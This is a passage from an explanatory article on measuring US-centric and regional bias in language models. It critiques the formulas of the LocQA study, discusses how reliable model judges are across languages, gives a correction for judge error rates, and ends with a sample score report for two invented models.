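Among locales that share a language, models favoured those with more speakers. In Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Regional bias rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in the number of speakers. The number of speakers accounts for 41 per cent of the variation between locales, so other factors matter too. For example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers, but models under-represented it, possibly because people there have published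 less text online.

### Instruction tuning and longer lists

Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow requests. The researchers compared about a dozen open models before and after this stage. They gave both versions of each model three neutral examples so that the untuned versions wouldn't fail merely because of the format.

US bias was higher after tuning in every model family, while regional bias tended to fall. The tuned models also listed more answers per question. The increase in the number of answers correlated with the increase in US bias (0.95) and with the fall in regional bias (0.47), though the second correlation could be due to chance with so few models. The researchers conclude that tuning trains models to offer several answers, and that the models then add the United States as the extra example.

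The formula for US bias explains part of this link. Suppose a language has five locales with five different answers, one of which is also the US answer. If a model correctly lists all five, the observed value is 1 because the US answer appears, the expected value is 0.2 because that answer is correct in one of the five locales, and the US bias is 0.8. A model that gave only the US answer would also score 0.8.

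This happens because the expected rate assumes one answer per reply, while the observed rate counts the US answer anywhere in a reply of any length. Models that list more correct answers therefore tend to have a higher US bias even if they don't favour the United States. In Spanish, a complete reply can't avoid this because it has to include the answer for the United States, which is one of the 20 locales.

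The regional bias measure has a similar flaw. If the model in the worked example had listed every correct answer for Mexico, Colombia and Spain, it would have scored 0.89 for Mexico and Colombia and 1.33 for Spain, as if it favoured Spain.

The breakdown into categories partly answers this objection. A complete list of correct local answers can't produce erasure, because erasure leaves the local answer out. It can't produce an intrusion like the Korean one either, since +1 isn't correct in North or South Korea. Some of the US bias is therefore real. But the researchers gave their grading model only the local answers and the US answer, so it couldn't record Japan's code when a Korean reply also included it. The researchers' explanation requires models to add the United States more often than other foreign countries, and the results can't show whether they do.

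Three changes would make the measure fairer:

- Split one point equally among the answers in each reply. The list of five then has an observed rate of 0.2 and a bias of 0, while the US answer alone still scores 0.8. Shared answers leave a small error. In the Spanish example, a complete list would score −0.08 instead of 0.
- Report separately the questions for which the US answer is wrong in every locale of the language.
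- Record the answers of several other large countries, so that testers can compare how often each one appears without a good reason.

### Errors that remain when the place is stated

The researchers also repeated the test with the place stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then calculated what share of each model's errors were US answers. This share tended to be higher for more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with more than 70 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the preference for US answers persists as models improve.

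A model can give the US answer in a larger share of its errors and still make fewer errors of that kind, so testers should report the number per 100 questions as well as the share. Suppose one model gets 40 questions in 100 wrong and gives the US answer in 10 per cent of those cases, while another gets 10 wrong and gives it in 20 per cent. The second model makes only two such errors, compared with the first model's four.

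The grading instructions for these replies may also inflate the share, because any mention of the US answer counts, even one made for comparison. A reply that gave the wrong age for Mexico and mentioned the American age as a contrast would count as an error in favour of the United States.

### Grading open answers with a model judge

Wang and Suresh labelled all their responses by hand, but this is too slow for tests with tens of thousands of replies. The simplest alternative is a program that checks whether the reply matches the gold answer exactly, but it marks correct replies wrong over harmless differences. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took correct answers from a reading benchmark called DROP and changed only the spelling or the format of dates and times. The exact-match score fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent. The sample was small, and the true fall could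 be from 36 to 92 points, but even a 36-point fall would matter in a location test, where users often expect British spellings and 24-hour times.

A model judge can match "31/01" with "January 31st" as the same date. For LocQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash first identified which local answers meant the same as the US one, such as "1 de enero" and "January 1st". It then compared each reply with the gold answers and listed those presented as correct, leaving out any mentioned only as a contrast. Because the judge is given the gold answers, it doesn't need to have learned the local facts.

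Testers can copy this approach by having the judge extract details instead of giving an overall mark. For each reply, it could record:

- every answer that the reply presents as correct, and the place attached to it
- whether the reply asks where the user is
- whether it mentions the user's location
- the words in the reply that support each entry.

A program can then apply the scoring rules. If the testers later change a rule, such as whether a labelled US answer passes, they can recalculate the scores without running the judge again. The quoted words also let a person check an entry quickly.

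### How far to trust LocQA's judge

The researchers compared 80 of the judge's decisions with human ones and found 92 per cent agreement. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 97 per cent. The sample also covers 12 languages and averages fewer than seven decisions per language, too few to show whether the judge is worse in Hindi than in French.

They then repeated the grading with GPT-5-mini. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 for US bias, 0.95 for regional bias and 0.85 for framing, so the choice between them makes little difference to which models look most biased. But the correlation would be just as high if both judges made the same mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges doesn't remove an error they share, such as marking down correct answers that are missing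 from the reference. Both of LocQA's judges were also among the 32 models tested.

In 18.2 per cent of replies from tuned models, the judge found neither a local gold answer nor the US one. The rate ranged from 11.3 per cent in English to 27.8 per cent in Hebrew, and from 5 to 51 per cent across models. This category includes refusals, replies too vague to contain an answer, and replies that only ask which country the user is in.

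Replies with no recognised answer lower a model's US bias score, because they count as not giving the US answer. A model that always asked for the country would have an observed rate of 0 and a score of about −0.26, as if it were biased against the United States. When the researchers left these replies out, the new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.81 with the old one, so the order was broadly the same, but some models must have changed places. A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies had no recognised answer.

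### Whether a judge shares the bias under test

A judge that has learned mostly American facts could mark a correct local answer wrong, even when given the gold answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the gold answers in four question sets with false ones and telling 13 judges to grade against them. When the false answers were plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the question set. Its accuracy on science questions fell by 49 points when the false answers were random. The most common failure was rejecting a reply that matched the supplied answer. Firmer instructions reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

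GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points in every condition, so a newer judge may avoid most of this problem. The false answers were also untrue everywhere, and a judge may more readily accept a local gold answer because it is true somewhere. Testers can check their own judge by submitting a correct and an incorrect reply for every locale, such as 112 and 911 for a user in Madrid. If the judge rejects 112 or accepts 911, they shouldn't use it for that question.

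Judges do much worse when no gold answer exists. *JuICE* (2026) tested whether they could find cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 long replies written for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers confirmed 7,470 errors. In one example, a story set in Indonesia mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate the scent with funerals.

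The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real errors that a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. No judge caught more than 48 per cent of the errors that people had found themselves. The six strongest judges found 38 to 69 per cent of plain factual errors about a culture but only 19 to 31 per cent of cases where a reply left out essential local context. The benchmark kept only errors that every human validator accepted, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been real problems, but a model judge with no local reference is still a poor way to grade advice about customs.

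The reliability of model judges also varies between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities and five model judges rated the same AI-generated stories with pictures. Every judge's scores correlated with the representatives' scores at 0.82 or higher for the Luo, but no judge's scores showed a statistically significant correlation for the AmaXhosa. Checking the judges in only one of these two communities would therefore have been misleading about their reliability in the other.

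A judge's bias does not always favour the United States. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of American and Chinese raters. On average, the models' ratings differed from the Americans' by 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. The models seldom gave the two lowest ratings, so on images that the Americans disliked, they were closer to the more favourable Chinese raters. The researchers used only five raters from each country and deliberately chose images on which the two groups were likely to disagree. Their advice to report agreement with each group separately applies to any test of customs, because agreement with humans depends on which humans the testers ask.

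Many researchers don't check their model judges in the languages they are testing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual research. Eight didn't compare the judge with human or gold labels, and some of the others did so only in English. Fifteen of the 33 used judges from a single model family.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, includes two useful checks. The researchers rescored every pair of replies with a judge from another company. They also rescored some pairs with the country names hidden, which changed the scores only slightly. In a location test, the answer often reveals the country, as a mention of 911 does, but testers can still hide the names when they grade tone or helpfulness.

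### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a fairly good judge can distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose a model gives the wrong country's answer in 100 of 1,000 replies. The judge flags 90 of them, but also wrongly flags 72 of the 900 good replies, or 8 per cent. The reported failure rate is 16.2 per cent, but the true rate is 10 per cent.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a standard correction that uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, here 0.90, and specificity is the share of good replies that it does not flag, here 0.92.

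true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.162 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.10

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also graded. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 such replies were enough to narrow the margin of error to 5 points either way.

Using the same set of human grades to correct an LLM judge's scores for every model is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and a correction that ignored this difference ranked the weaker model higher. Testers should therefore have people grade some replies from each model. They also need graded replies in each language, because a judge that works well in English may miss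 errors in Bengali.

### A sample score report

The table below shows results for two invented models. The testers asked 200 questions twice, once with the user's location stated and once without it. They also set 100 tasks that didn't call for a location, each with a location in the user's profile.

| What the testers measured | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness, place stated** | | |
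| Right answer for the place | 96% | 84% |
| Wrong answer | 3% | 2% |
| No answer, because the model asked for the place again | 1% | 14% |
| **Clarification, place unknown** | | |
| Asked for the place | 10% | 60% |
| Answered and said which place or places the answer covers | 30% | 18% |
| **Assumed location, place unknown** | | |
| US answer without a label | 45% | 5% |
| Another single country's answer without a label | 3% | 4% |
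| Shared answer without a label, so the assumed place is unclear | 9% | 10% |
| No usable answer | 3% | 3% |
| **Location leakage** | | |
| Mentioned the user's location in a task that didn't call for it | 8% | 34% |

The clarification and assumed-location rows add up to 100 per cent for each model, because every reply to a question that doesn't state a place falls into exactly one of them. Shared answers have their own row so that they don't count as evidence for any country. When the question states a place, a shared answer counts as right.

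A single average could combine the share of right answers, the share of replies that asked for or named the place, and the share of tasks without leakage. Model A would then score (96 + 40 + 92) ÷ 3 and Model B (84 + 78 + 66) ÷ 3, both of which equal 76 per cent.

The average doesn't show that Model A gives an unlabelled US answer to almost half of the questions that don't name a place. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) calls a similar mistake, such as choosing the US meaning of a request over the British one, a "default entity trap". Model B gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Model A, but the average makes it look less accurate because most of the correctness marks it lost were for asking for a place that the user had already given.

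The better choice depends on the product. On a public website with no information about its visitors' locations, Model A would often give people American rules without saying so, and Model B would be safer. In an app that always supplies the user's country, Model A's main weakness would rarely show, but Model B would annoy people by asking for a country it already had and by mentioning their location in a third of unrelated tasks. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that remember their users, treats such unnecessary personal details as a separate failure that a high correctness score doesn't offset.

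A published report would also need the following:

- the results for each region and for emergency questions, with any weights used in the overall figures
- the share of paired tests in which the model got both places right
- the margin of error for each figure, which is about 5 points for Model B's 84 per cent and 9 for its 34 per cent
- the judge's name and version, and its sensitivity and specificity in each language
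- the date of the test and the way the testers supplied the location.

Opinion questions need a separate table because their scores are distances from survey results. Averaging a distance with a percentage of correct answers gives a number with no clear meaning.
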